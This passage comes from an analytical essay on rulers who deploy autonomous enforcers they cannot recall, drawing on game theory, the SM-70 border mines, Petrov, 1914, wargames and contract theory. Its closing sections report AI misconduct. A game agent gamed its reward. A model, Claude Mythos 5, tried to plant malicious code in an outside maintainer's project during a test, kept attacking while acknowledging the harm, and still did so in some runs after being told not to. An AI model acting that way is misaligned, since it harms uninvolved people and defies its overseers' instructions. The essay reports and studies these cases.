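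But the model assumes that mobilised forces always succeed. In Leipzig, the regime mobilised a force of 8,000 and still lost control of the streets. Machines that cannot refuse orders make the assumption more realistic, although they could still face a crowd too large for them to control. A ruler who relies on them permanently will also have few chances to find out how many people want him gone.

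### The SM-70 on the inner German border

East Germany used a simple automatic enforcer against its own people for more than a decade. It mounted SM-70 mines, which were funnels filled with explosive and metal fragments, on the fence along its border with West Germany, pointing into East German territory. *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, a page from Stasi Mediathek, the online archive of Stasi records, explains that pressure on the tripwires, or a release of their tension, closed an electrical circuit and set off the charge. No guard had to decide to fire, and deer, birds, wind and snow also set the mines off.

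Chronik der Mauer, a German history site, puts the number of devices at about 60,000. BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border* gives about 37,200 along 385 kilometres for 1983. The Berlin Wall had none.

A machine can deter escapes more easily than protests. The fence marked the line, and almost anyone could stay away from it. Would-be escapers usually had to go alone or in small groups to avoid being caught, so they could not reduce their risk by waiting for thousands of others to join them.

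The government gave up part of the deterrent effect by denying that the devices existed. Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in West Germany, dismantled one and took it west in March 1976 to prove that they did. A Stasi squad shot him dead a month later when he tried to take another, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*. Hertle and Sälter (2006) found that the authorities hid deaths at the border whenever they could, sometimes even from the victims' families. They seem to have cared more about the country's reputation than about making the threat vivid, though rumours of self-firing guns probably frightened people anyway.

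It is hard to tell how many escapes the SM-70 prevented. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistische Aufstellung über die Zahl der Übersiedler und Flüchtlinge (1961–1990)* shows that the number of people who escaped over the border fortifications had already fallen from 8,507 in 1961 to 901 in 1970, the year the first devices went up. It rose to 1,842 in 1973, then fell to 283 in 1982. The figures include Berlin.

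Most people who tried to escape never reached the fence. An East German army study counted 4,956 attempts between January 1974 and November 1979. Police arrested four-fifths of these people in the outer restricted zone, while the SM-70 killed or injured 43, and 12 got past it. Border forces also killed more people than mines did. According to figures from Berlin prosecutors, reprinted by the schoolbook publisher Klett, gunfire or other violence by border forces killed 136 people after the Wall was built, and mines of all kinds killed 33.

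On 5 October 1983 Honecker announced that East Germany would dismantle the devices, and the last were gone by the end of 1984. Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to a United Nations convention that took effect for East Germany in December 1983 and prohibited using mines against civilians. East Germany also needed credit from West Germany, whose government wanted the devices removed.

Escapes did not rise at first, with 192 in 1984 and 160 in 1985, but they reached 590 in 1988. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that escapes in Bavaria had fallen from 25 in 1982 to 13 in 1983, when some devices had already gone, and that border police there thought East Germany was building up barriers further inland. East Germany also let 34,982 people emigrate legally in 1984, up from 7,729 the year before, so fewer people who wanted to leave had to risk the fence. The devices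 may have deterred people while in place, but by 1984 the government could evidently manage without them.

Honecker was able to stop the border guards' shooting far more quickly than the SM-70s. In 1988 his defence minister had told a newspaper that there had never been an order to shoot. According to a record in the Stasi Mediathek, Honecker sent word the following spring that if no such order existed, nobody could shoot at people who were fleeing. Work crews had taken more than a year to disable the SM-70s, and until they reached a stretch of fence, anyone who touched a live wire there could still die.

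## What the ruler loses in a crisis

East Germany could take a year to disable its SM-70s because nobody needed them stopped by a particular hour. In a crisis, a ruler may have only minutes to call off an attack that began by mistake, or a few days to drop a policy that has stopped working. He may also want to offer to stop in exchange for a concession.

### Standing down

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018). Stanislav Petrov, who was monitoring the computers that searched satellite data for signs of an American attack, judged the warning to be false. Tensions were already high. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Soviet forces had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier. That spring, President Reagan had announced a missile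 shield that threatened to upset the nuclear balance.

Petrov was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. He doubted the warning partly because ground radar did not confirm it, and partly because the system had counted only five missiles, when he had learned to expect hundreds in a first strike.

A rough calculation shows how much he could infer from the small number of missiles. Suppose the alarm alone left him thinking an attack was as likely as a fault. If one in a hundred real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and half of all faults would show so few, the probability of an attack falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2 per cent.

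A programmer could have built this reasoning into a machine, much as Kahn set his trigger at five explosions. But the programmer would have had to think of it beforehand, while Petrov only had to notice during the alarm that something did not fit. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the wargame designer Yuna Wong recalls Schelling's remark that even the most intelligent people cannot list things that have not occurred to them.

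Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he believed that another officer on that shift might have reported the attack as real. A final human decision is of little use if the person making it knows nothing that the machine doesn't, or is unwilling to contradict it.

A ruler whose machine mistakes a funeral for a protest has less at stake, but his loss is similar. In the challenge game, his payoff is 10 if he can stop the machine in time and 1 if he can't. Being unable to stop it after a false alarm therefore loses him 9, more than the 6 he loses by conceding to a real protest.

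### Changing course

A machine can also do exactly what its designers intended after the policy behind it has stopped making sense.

For nearly three years, Chinese local officials enforced strict pandemic controls, partly through the health codes on people's phones. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and the blank-paper protests followed in November. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping easing of the controls since the pandemic began. Officials who had spoken of a "people's war" against the virus now stressed that its latest variant was weaker.

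Any system that sorts people by risk needs a cutoff, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the Chinese authorities tighten theirs at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it. They call these swings "threshold whiplash" and treat them as a weakness. But loosening the controls also gave the government a way out of a confrontation that it might otherwise have had to end by force.

If machines that the government could not recall had guarded the doors of apartment blocks and stopped everyone with a red health code, they would have kept blocking residents who had heard on television that they were free to go out. The government could have got round this by turning every code green, just as officials in Henan had turned some codes red. A machine that follows a database is beyond recall only if nobody can edit the database, so a ruler who wanted to bind himself would also have to give up the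 power to edit it.

It is unclear how much the protests contributed to the reversal. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, and the new variant was already spreading despite the controls. Whatever the main reason, nobody writing the rules in early 2020 could have foreseen these conditions in any detail.

The reversal was also badly prepared. It came in winter, when many old people were not fully vaccinated, and the wave of infections that followed killed a great many people. A ruler may use the power to change course badly, but without it he cannot correct even a mistake he recognises.

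### Having something to offer

Once repression has begun, both sides may want it to end. In the challenge game, repression gives the ruler a payoff of 1 and the opposition −15. Suppose that a few minutes after the shooting starts, the organisers offer to clear the square and cancel next week's march if it stops. If this deal is worth 6 to the ruler and −5 to the opposition, both sides gain from it. But the ruler can accept only if he can recall the machines. If he can't, the organisers have no reason to offer him anything and might as well try to wreck the machines.

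Leys imagines a similar problem in a war between the United States and China. The United States sends out a few autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. During the talks, a submersible that has received no news of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

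In this story, the Americans have lost the power of recall only temporarily and unintentionally, but they still cannot credibly promise peace. Leys contrasts them with Japan in 1945, which could still assure the United States that peace would hold because its holdouts were too isolated to do much harm.

Another of Leys's scenarios suggests that a machine can sometimes make peace easier. A Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet with several politicians aboard, and Russia blames the autonomous targeting system. Nobody can check the claim, but it gives the United States an excuse not to retaliate on behalf of its ally. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." The excuse would be less convincing if the ruler had announced that he was deliberately giving up control. Even a forgiving opponent would probably want him to switch the system off, which he could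 not do.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the opposite case, that being unable to yield can win a negotiation. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it.

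Being unable to yield can also protect someone from extortion. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a person who cannot open the vault. Similarly, plotters who captured a ruler could not force him to call off machines he had no power to stop. This protection might appeal to a ruler who fears a coup more than a protest.

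These tactics work only if the other side can still give way. The robber can leave and the seller can lower his price. But if the seller had already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there would be no sale. Schelling points out that a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed, and can only make the threatened disaster certain. A crowd could also be unable to give way, either because police have closed the bridges behind it or because its leaders cannot reach everyone in it.

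People can also often find a way out of a commitment. Schelling describes, under the heading "casuistry", how a negotiator can reinterpret an old vow so that a concession seems consistent with it, sometimes with the opponent's help. A ruler who has vowed to crush any demonstration might let one pass if the marchers carry icons and call it a pilgrimage. Police officers can go along with that fiction, but a machine set to attack any crowd of more than 500 would still fire.

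Even the bet on the house can be undone, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The third party has reason to agree, since he would get nothing if the house sold for $16,000. A ruler's opponents could likewise look for an engineer who still knows how to disable the machines. If there is one, they could bargain with that engineer instead of the ruler.

### How rare crises must become

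Whether deterrence is worth these losses depends largely on how often crises still happen. In the challenge game, peace is worth 10 to the ruler, a concession 4 and repression 1. Let c be the share of months with a crisis if he keeps recall and concedes each time. Let d be the share of months in which a machine beyond recall attacks, whether because people challenged it or because of a false alarm. His average monthly payoff with recall is

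10(1 − c) + 4c = 10 − 6c,

and with the machine it is

10(1 − d) + d = 10 − 9d.

The ruler loses 9 in each crisis with the machine and 6 without it. He is better off with the machine only if 9d is less than 6c, so d must be below two thirds of c. The machine must therefore prevent more than a third of the crises he would otherwise face.

A ruler who faces protests in 12 months out of 100 averages 9.28 if he can recall the machine. A machine he cannot recall improves on this only if it attacks in fewer than 8 months out of 100. If it deters all but two of the protests, he benefits only if it raises fewer than six false alarms in those 100 months, or about one every 500 days.

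Keeping false alarms rare enough would be hard. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. If a machine checked the square once a day and wrongly detected a protest on 1 per cent of ordinary days, it would raise about 30 false alarms in 100 months, five times as many as the ruler can tolerate.

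Machines aimed at a foreign army could make the same kind of mistake. Leys imagines American weapons near the Korean border that would strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border. Once the weapons decided to strike, they would cut contact with their commanders. He warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set them off.

The standard is much stricter if repression would bring civil war, with a payoff of −50 to the ruler. His average payoff with the machine is then 10 − 60d, so d must be below a tenth of c. If protests occur in 12 months out of 100, he benefits from the machine only if it attacks no more than once in that time. The two protests that it failed to deter would already leave him worse off than without it, even if it never raised a false alarm.

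The comparison leaves out some effects. If every concession encourages another protest, c will rise over time and the machine will look better. But false alarms may also provoke protests, which would raise d further.

The ruler will also find d much harder to estimate than c. He can estimate c from how often he has faced protests, but he can learn how often the machine attacks only after deploying it, when he can no longer stop it.

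### When both sides commit themselves

A rival government can also build a machine, as in Kahn's story of the rival criminal codes. In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled two negotiators who can each try, at a small cost, to bind themselves before talks begin. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they found that if such attempts sometimes fail, both negotiators may attempt aggressive, incompatible commitments. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the talks end in deadlock with probability q², which is 81 per cent when q = 0.9.

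Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 10, which they would split equally if neither were committed. The first expects the second to try to bind itself to demanding everything. If the second succeeds, the first gets nothing whether it yields or the talks fail, so it loses almost nothing by trying to bind itself too. If the second fails and the first succeeds, the first gets 10 instead of 5. The second can reason the same way, so both try to bind themselves.

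This works only if deadlock is no worse than giving in. Suppose instead that each government loses L in a clash. By trying to commit, the first government then gains 5q(1 − q) on average but loses q²L, so the attempt is worthwhile only if L is below 5(1 − q)/q, which is about 0.56 when q = 0.9. If a clash means war, a government that is sure its rival will try to commit does better to yield. But each government would prefer that the other yield, as in the game of chicken.

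People in a laboratory experiment avoided most of these deadlocks. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Germany divide €12 in pairs. One player made an offer that the other could accept or refuse. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first bind herself irrevocably to a minimum share. Nobody demanded €10, which a selfish responder should do in theory, since the proposer would still get €2. Responders' demands averaged about €6.40 across this version and another in which both players could bind themselves at the same time.

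When both players could commit, their demands clustered even more closely around an equal split. In the late rounds, nearly every pair reached an agreement in both versions with commitment, while pairs without commitment still often failed to agree.

Rulers may find it harder to reach a deal than the students did. An equal split of €12 was an obvious compromise, a failed deal cost a pair only €10, and each student played 16 rounds, so they could learn from failures. A government and an opposition that disagree about who should rule have no such obvious compromise, and their first failure to agree could lead to a massacre.

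*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) reaches a similarly hopeful theoretical result. In its model, two sides bargain repeatedly, and incompatible commitments destroy only what was at stake in that period. If the sides are patient and commitments are easy to make, there are solutions in which both commit to an equal split in almost every period. These solutions also depend on both sides surviving to bargain again.

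Computer programs allow a stronger kind of commitment, one that depends on what the other side has committed to. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls these absolute commitments and uses the British letters of last resort to explain them. Suppose a new prime minister learns that enemy spies will read her letter, and that the enemy has ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would bring on the attack, while ordering restraint would leave Britain without a deterrent.

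If she had committed first, she could have announced that Britain would renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would attack them immediately if they did not. That would have left her enemies, instead of her, without a good choice. The outcome depends on who commits first, and afterwards neither side can stop its program.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, use the example of people selling ice lollies along a path to show how much the first mover can gain. Suppose a lolly is worth 1 to a customer who buys it at once, and a tenth less for each seller the customer walks past. Competition then prevents the first seller from charging more than 0.1. But a first seller who can make an absolute commitment can threaten to undercut any rival who refuses to charge more than the first seller does. The rivals give in, and the first seller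 can charge the full 1.

Rival governments would therefore have a reason to switch on their machines in a hurry, perhaps before testing them properly. But Landis and Schwartzbach mainly study smart contracts, which are programs on public blockchains that anyone can read and nobody can change. In 2024 they thought the lolly seller's tactic was not yet practical even there. Governments are unlikely to publish their weapons' code, so a government might not know what its rival's machine would do, or even which of them had committed first.

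### The mobilisation plans of 1914

One well-known explanation of the First World War is that governments had made military plans they could not stop. In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that these plans led statesmen into a war they had not intended. By 1914 the great powers had detailed timetables for moving millions of soldiers by rail. Germany's plan was especially rigid because it called for an attack through Belgium within days of mobilisation, in the hope of defeating France before Russia was ready.

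Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He accepted that German mobilisation meant war, but argued that political leaders across Europe knew this. When Russia's leaders ordered general mobilisation, they understood how Germany was likely to respond. They went ahead because they had come to believe war was unavoidable, not because their generals had taken the decision away from them.

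Some events of that week support Trachtenberg. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it the same evening, after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. He ordered it again the next day, once his foreign minister had persuaded him that he had no choice.

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II wrongly believed that Britain had offered to keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send his whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, protested that nobody could improvise such a move. Wilhelm's staff nevertheless sent an order to halt the division that was about to enter Luxembourg. Later that night, after learning that Britain had made no such offer, Wilhelm let the advance continue.

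Both rulers were under great pressure not to change their plans, and doing so might have left their armies in disorder. But they could still issue a new order, and people were there to carry it out. If the tsar's order of 29 July had started a machine that he could not recall, his second thoughts that evening would have made no difference.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

Most evidence on how leaders might handle a crisis involving autonomous weapons comes from wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early one, in which China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous systems and artificial intelligence.

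The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves. To show resolve, the United States and Japan held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, but China only watched. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, which failed.

In the war game, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

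RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A machine that its ruler cannot recall might therefore fail to recognise an offer to back down, and the ruler could not step in to accept it.

RAND expected escalation to be least likely when people make most of the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and a lost drone gives less cause for revenge. It expected escalation to be most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

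A single game is weak evidence, and this one did not test systems that cannot be recalled. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and people decided to sink the submarine. Wong, who led the study, said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The game is better evidence that people can misread an opponent's machines, as the American players did with the one-ship blockade.

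Later games have not settled how much autonomy matters. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, ran randomised crisis games that varied how far a rival had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 107 national security experts a scenario closer to a false alarm, in which an autonomous weapon, set to fire automatically, mistakenly killed Chinese personnel during a crisis over Taiwan. It compared their decisions with those of language models playing the same roles, and found that the experts and the models broadly agreed but clearly differed on particular actions.

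*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows what causes such players to escalate. Another article in War on the Rocks (2026) cautions that games between language models reveal little about a real nuclear crisis, because people would still be in control. That objection would be much weaker if governments had handed that control to similar models and could not take it back.

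## Programming before deployment as the ruler's main control

A ruler who cannot direct a machine during a crisis can still program it beforehand. He chooses what it will attack and when it will stop, and he cannot revise those choices as he learns more unless he has kept a way to reprogram it. He is therefore more like a legislator than a commander, because he must write the rules for dealing with a crowd before he can see it.

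When a legislator's law covers a case nobody had in mind, a police officer can choose not to enforce it, a court can read it narrowly, and parliament can amend it. The ruler also lacks these remedies, because a machine that cannot be recalled will apply the rule anyway.

In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, local officials had to judge whether 8,000 men could stop 70,000 marchers, and decide whether to withdraw them without word from Berlin. If the city had been guarded by machines that no one could recall, someone would have had to answer both questions weeks earlier, when the marches were much smaller.

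### What the ruler has to decide in advance

The ruler first has to define a violation. Suppose his rule forbids any gathering of more than 500 people in the main square. Then the national football team wins a tournament, and thousands of people come out to celebrate. He could have exempted any crowd with a permit. But if officials can issue permits after a crowd has gathered, protest organisers will again expect him to give way and license their protest once it has begun. To keep the threat believable, he has to stop issuing permits some days before an event, which again endangers crowds that gather at short notice, like the football fans.

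The ruler also has to decide how much force the machine will use, which affects how reliably it must act. In the challenge game, the machine has to attack more than one protest in four to deter protest, because repression costs the opposition 15 and a concession gains it 5. If the machine used tear gas, and repression cost the opposition only 5, it would have to act against more than half of all protests. A ruler who prefers milder force may therefore have to let the machine act on weaker evidence, which will cause more false alarms, though each will do less harm.

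The program also needs a rule for ending the attack. Perimeter's designers gave it a rule for switching itself off that depended on whether it could still reach the general staff. A police machine programmed to fire until a square is empty would keep firing if wounded people could not leave. If the machine spares anyone who lies down, protesters can lie down when it fires and stand up when it stops. If it stops after ten minutes, they can shelter for ten minutes and come back. A police officer can often tell surrender from a trick, but a programmer has to find a sign of surrender that protesters cannot fake.

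The ruler makes all these choices before he knows how large the crowd will be, what it will demand, or perhaps even whether it will support him. During an attempted coup in July 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, appeared on television by video call and urged his supporters to go out into the streets. They did, and the coup failed. If he had earlier sent out machines programmed to attack any large crowd, they would have fired on the people defending him.

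### Why no program covers every case

Economists and lawyers have long studied this difficulty in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what an agent earns for every possible action in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a contract with a reward function, the formula that sets how much each action is worth to a machine in each situation. The paper argues that even careful designers will nearly always get the formula wrong somewhere.

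People cannot anticipate every situation, and anticipating more of them takes time and money. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Other terms are useless because nobody can check whether their conditions are met. A ruler might want his machine to spare people who joined a protest by accident, but camera footage cannot show why someone is there.

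The number of cases also doubles with each yes-or-no fact that matters to the decision. Twenty such facts (whether it is dark, whether there are children in the crowd, whether anyone is armed) can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A ruler who spent one minute on each combination, eight hours a day, would need about six years. He would instead write general rules that cover many cases each, without having examined most of those cases. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about language models, which have far too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to define the right response to each.

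An autonomous enforcer keeps running when its program doesn't cover a situation, whereas the parties to a contract can dispute a gap and have a court fill it. If a kind of crowd that nobody foresaw enters the square, the machine's default determines whether it fires. If the ruler has programmed it to attack everything he hasn't exempted, it will kill people he had no wish to harm. If it attacks only what he has listed, protesters will look for something he left off the list.

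Human agents handle gaps in their instructions better than machines do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier research on AI safety, in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only the boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that other people would blame her for breaking it, and she reads her contract as if it included a term about vases.

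Adding a rule about vases to the robot's program would not solve the general problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will need some ability to predict what a community would condemn. That ability would be a problem for a ruler who wanted an enforcer to shoot at marchers, since most communities condemn doing so.

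People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, when they expect to know more later. They plan to renegotiate, or they trust a better-informed court to fill in the terms. A ruler who gives up the power to recall his enforcers can do neither, so he has to write the whole contract at the start.

Some of what a ruler wants is easier to measure than the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who explained why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary even though it could easily pay them by test results. It might do so because paying by results would draw effort away from teaching that tests do not capture. Cameras can count the people left in a square, but they cannot show whether the city will go on strike the next day. If engineers train a machine to empty the square as fast as possible, it may do so in ways that make a strike more likely.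 The ruler might do better with a machine that clears the square more slowly.

Another remedy from economics is to give the agent the employer's own interests instead of refining the instructions. An owner can do this by selling the firm to the manager, who then keeps the profits. The equivalent for a machine would be to give it all the ruler's preferences, but this would undermine the threat. Once a protest has begun in the challenge game, the ruler would rather concede, so a machine that shared all his preferences would not fire. The ruler cannot just tell the machine to do what he would want, because he needs it to follow his wishes about football crowds and disregard them about protests.

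### The calibration dilemma

Since no sensor is perfect, the ruler also has to decide how sure the machine must be before it acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and Anastasopoulos said in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that "there's no perfect setting". With a higher cutoff, the machine catches fewer innocent people but also misses more real opponents.

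In a more extreme version of the earlier false-alarm example, only ten people in a million are real threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so someone it flags has only about a one in a thousand chance of being a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better technology cannot remove the dilemma, but this arithmetic does not prove it. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag only ten innocent people, about as many as the real threats. Repeated tests could also help. If the tests made unrelated mistakes, a second test with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and a third would cut them to one. But their mistakes are likely to be related, since a student who reads banned websites for a thesis may look suspicious to every test.

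Human reviewers are useful partly because they make different mistakes from software. But they are slow, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, and alerts pile up. If each alert took an hour to review, 10,000 of them would keep one person busy for about five years. If a machine fires without waiting for approval, no one can review its decision first.

Detecting an open protest is easier than predicting who will become a dissident. As an example with invented figures, suppose the sensors in the main square check for a protest once a day and the ruler can choose from three settings.

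| Evidence the machine needs | Chance that it attacks a real protest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | One every 100 days |
| Moderate | 70% | One every 3 years or so |
| Strong | 30% | One every 27 years or so |

A ruler who wanted to stop every protest by force would have to choose the first row and accept three or four massacres a year for no reason. But a ruler who wants to deter protests only needs the chance of attack to be greater than one in four. He can require strong evidence before an attack, which would let most protests pass, and still deter the opposition from protesting. The dilemma is therefore milder when the system only has to deter protests than when it has to stop every one.

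The margin is small, though. In the earlier example of a food shortage, people stayed at home only if the chance of attack exceeded one in two. The strong-evidence setting would therefore fail to deter them, and the machine would attack three protests in ten. The moderate setting would deter people with or without a shortage, but it would produce about nine times as many false alarms. The ruler has to choose a setting without knowing whether there will be a shortage.

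He would also find it hard to check the figures in the table. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms happen on fewer than one quiet day in 10,000, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 quiet days without a false alarm. That would take 82 years in a single square. They could watch 100 squares for 300 days instead, but that period might not include rare events such as a royal funeral.

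The people who supply the data also have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance, while companies overstate the reliability of what they sell. If a ruler can adjust his machine, he may discover these distortions after a few mistakes and correct for them. Otherwise the machine will keep using whatever his officials told him before he deployed it.

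### How a fixed cutoff ages

Even a well-chosen cutoff stops working as people learn to stay below it. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When people learn that the authorities track phones, they leave their phones at home. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists have worn make-up designed to confuse face recognition.

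Repression can also spoil the data from which a system learns. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how coded language and self-censorship leave censorship software outdated and with less to learn from. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that the more repressive a government is, the less useful information its training data will contain, and that collecting more data does not easily fix this. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), an earlier summary of this research, reports that accuracy falls further in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think. An enforcer trained in quiet years might therefore be least accurate when the ruler most needs it. This research concerns censorship of text, however, and may apply less to the policing of crowds, which are harder to disguise than opinions.

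Governments normally respond by adjusting their systems. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion to register details of their algorithms and update the entries when the algorithms change. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a contest in which the authorities and the public keep responding to each other.

If the ruler cannot adjust his machine after deployment, only the public can adapt. Suppose protesters' new tricks reduce the machine's chance of recognising a protest by a tenth each year. On the strong-evidence setting, the chance of attack falls from 30 per cent to 27 per cent after one year and 24 per cent after two. The machine then still attacks some protests but no longer deters them, because the chance of attack is below the one in four needed for deterrence. On the moderate setting, the chance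 takes ten years to fall below that level. A ruler who expects people to adapt therefore has a reason to make the machine more aggressive than he initially needs, and to accept the extra false alarms.

Over time, the enforcer will also attack a different mix of people. As experienced organisers learn how to avoid it, more of its victims will be newcomers and passers-by, whom the ruler had little reason to fear.

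### Written rules and learned systems

The SM-70 mines on the East German border fired when something touched a tripwire. This rule was simple enough for people who knew about the tripwires to predict the result, but the mines could not distinguish a refugee from a deer.

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from written rules. A ruler could tell such a system, in ordinary language, to stop political protests but leave mourners and football fans alone. It might recognise a funeral that turned into a protest, which a simple rule about the number of people could not do. But nobody would know exactly which gatherings it would count as protests, and they might not be the ones the ruler intended.

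In one early example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to learn to win races. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that it instead learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points, and never finished the course.

Developers now try to train models to understand what people mean. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. In October 2026, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI is in effect accepting that its instructions are an incomplete contract and trying to train models to fill the gaps sensibly.

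According to Ifeng's *OpenAI Restructures Its AI Model Guide* (2026), OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised many of the document's new examples because their answers were so obvious that they taught neither models nor readers what to do in a hard case. A ruler giving examples to his own machine could easily make the same mistake, since clear cases are the easiest to think of.

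OpenAI also relies on human oversight, which a ruler gives up when he gives up recall. A machine trained to follow his intent might correctly conclude that, once a protest had begun, he would not want a massacre. He could tell it to follow only the intentions he had at deployment. It would then have to judge whether he had failed to foresee a particular crowd, in which case it should spare them, or had foreseen it and would merely regret the attack.

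An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can recognise that an action is harmful and still attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. The model tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

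Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation, which they described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, even in every run with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and conduct, although for some this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

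The researchers then explicitly instructed Mythos 5 not to attack, but it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction was evidently much more effective than the model's own knowledge of the harm, which supports using written prohibitions even in a learned system. But a 12 per cent failure rate would be far too high for an armed machine that nobody could stop.

The model often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was part of the exercise, but never clearly bad reasons for believing he was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think training that favours finishing the task may be the cause, but they call their evidence indirect. An enforcer with the same bias might tend to classify doubtful cases as protests, because a protest would give it a task to carry out.

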